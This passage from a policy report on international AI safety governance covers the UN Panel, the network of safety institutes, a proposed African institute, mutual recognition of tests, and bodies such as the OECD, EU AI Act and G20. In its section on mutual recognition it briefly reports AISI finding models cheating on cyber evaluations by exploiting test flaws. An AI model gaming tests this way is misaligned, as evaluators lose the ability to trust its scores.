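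Confidentiality is the main obstacle, especially since some of the Panel's members work for the developers' rivals. It would be easier for each Network member to start by sending the Panel a yearly list of its published evaluations, with the conditions and known faults of each test. The Panel could then ask about anything unclear. Members would break no promises to developers, and the Panel would be less likely to overlook a test such as AISI's in April.

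Agreements between pairs of countries already do part of what a wider Network would do. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. In June Britain issued a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany, which did not join the Network in its own right. Such agreements are easier to reach than full membership, but they favour countries that already have something to offer in return.

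PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a larger grouping that Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in an October article for Project Syndicate. Under their plan, middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and South Africa would share testing facilities, jointly fund safety research, and make access to their markets depend on testing. The market-access condition is the best part of the plan because it gives companies a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on goodwill. It would also be hard to maintain, since any member that wanted a new model quickly could waive the testing requirement.

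Expanding the Network to fifty members would make it more representative, but they would probably agree on less. The current ten took a year to agree on eight fairly basic principles. Giving observer seats to the UN and to countries building their own institutes would avoid this problem, but observers would not gain practical experience from running the tests.

Regional institutes are only an idea so far. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated safety institute, not even Kenya, which belongs to the Network. Only 26.8 percent of the African states in its data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The paper proposed an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly AI safety forum under the African Union.

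Proponents of an African AI safety institute define safety more broadly than AISI does. They worry about election interference, police use of facial recognition, and job losses, as well as risks from frontier models. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false claims and worsened ethnic tensions. Such an institute would apply the methods of national safety institutes to problems that the UN includes under "trustworthy", so it could combine the two approaches better than any existing body.

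A regional institute would also help the Panel. According to Berliner Zeitung, the Panel has published a paper on the value of testing in local languages, and Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said in Bridgetown that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. But a regional institute would need computing power, steady funding and staff who could earn much more at companies. The Bridgetown meeting ended without firm funding for anything, although participants discussed sharing computer chips within regions. The African proposal also covers more than a small institute could handle at first, but testing open-weight models in the largest African languages would be a manageable start.

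Mutual recognition of tests is the most ambitious link and the furthest from being achieved. The Network has agreed on principles but not on standard reports, and AISI does not certify models, so there is no British certificate for Kenya to accept. Test results are also easy to misread. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, where a model can get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A government that accepts a foreign result has to trust that the foreign staff noticed any cheating.

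The EU AI Act allows testing bodies in another country to certify high-risk systems for the European market if the EU has an agreement with that country. This applies only to systems that need an outside assessment. Suppliers of hiring programs can mostly assess their own products, so there would be little outside assessment for a foreign audit to replace. The arrangement doesn't cover frontier models.

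Finance may offer a better precedent than trade in goods. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, proposed in Foreign Affairs in December a new body for AI standards modelled on those that oversee global finance. One such body, the Basel Committee, writes rules for banks that have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. Most large countries adopt them, partly because banks from countries that don't may have trouble doing business abroad. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because banks fail in public and regulators have decades of evidence on what makes them fail, while AI evaluators have a few years of tests and a small number of incidents.

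### The other arrangements

Many organisations besides the UN and the institutes work in this field. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes tools for keeping track of them. Six organisations matter most here.

**The OECD**, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019 and has since absorbed the Global Partnership on AI. Its most useful work for the gaps above is on AI incidents. It collects cases from news reports, and in 2025 it published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria. Governments that want a global system could start from that format, but they would still need someone to receive the reports, since news stories cover only the incidents that become public.

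**The G7's Hiroshima AI Process** produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Companies publish answers to a common questionnaire, run by the OECD, about how they follow the code. This makes it easier to compare companies, but nobody checks the answers. The institutes could check them for the companies whose models they test, if the developers agreed.

**The EU's AI Act** is the only one of the six with real enforcement powers over developers. It applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever the company is based, so the AI Office has a reach that the UN lacks. Countries outside the EU may benefit, because a developer that fixes a model for Europe will often fix it for everyone. But they have no vote on the rules, and a company can keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere.

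**The Council of Europe's AI convention**, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the treaty. Unlike the UN's resolutions, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. Its subject is close to UNESCO's. It leaves out national security, and each state can choose how to apply it to private companies, so it adds little to the institutes' work on frontier models. It may do more for a rejected job applicant, because it requires states to provide ways to challenge decisions that affect a person's rights.

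**The AI summits** focused on safety at Bletchley, but later hosts widened the agenda to investment and development. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the Dialogue meets in New York, and the same ministers may attend both. The summits can move faster than the UN because the host chooses the guests and the agenda, but many governments trust them less for the same reason.

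The G20 has become a rival forum for AI safety. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on the subject at the end of 2027. Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the effort but notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

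Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** in July 2025 in Shanghai, its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and said that the UN should remain the main channel for governance. It would overlap most with the UN's capacity-building work and compete with American offers of technology. It could also give Chinese testing bodies a place to work with foreign evaluators, which the Network does not give them. But China emphasized development more than testing, so other governments would have to ask for that cooperation.
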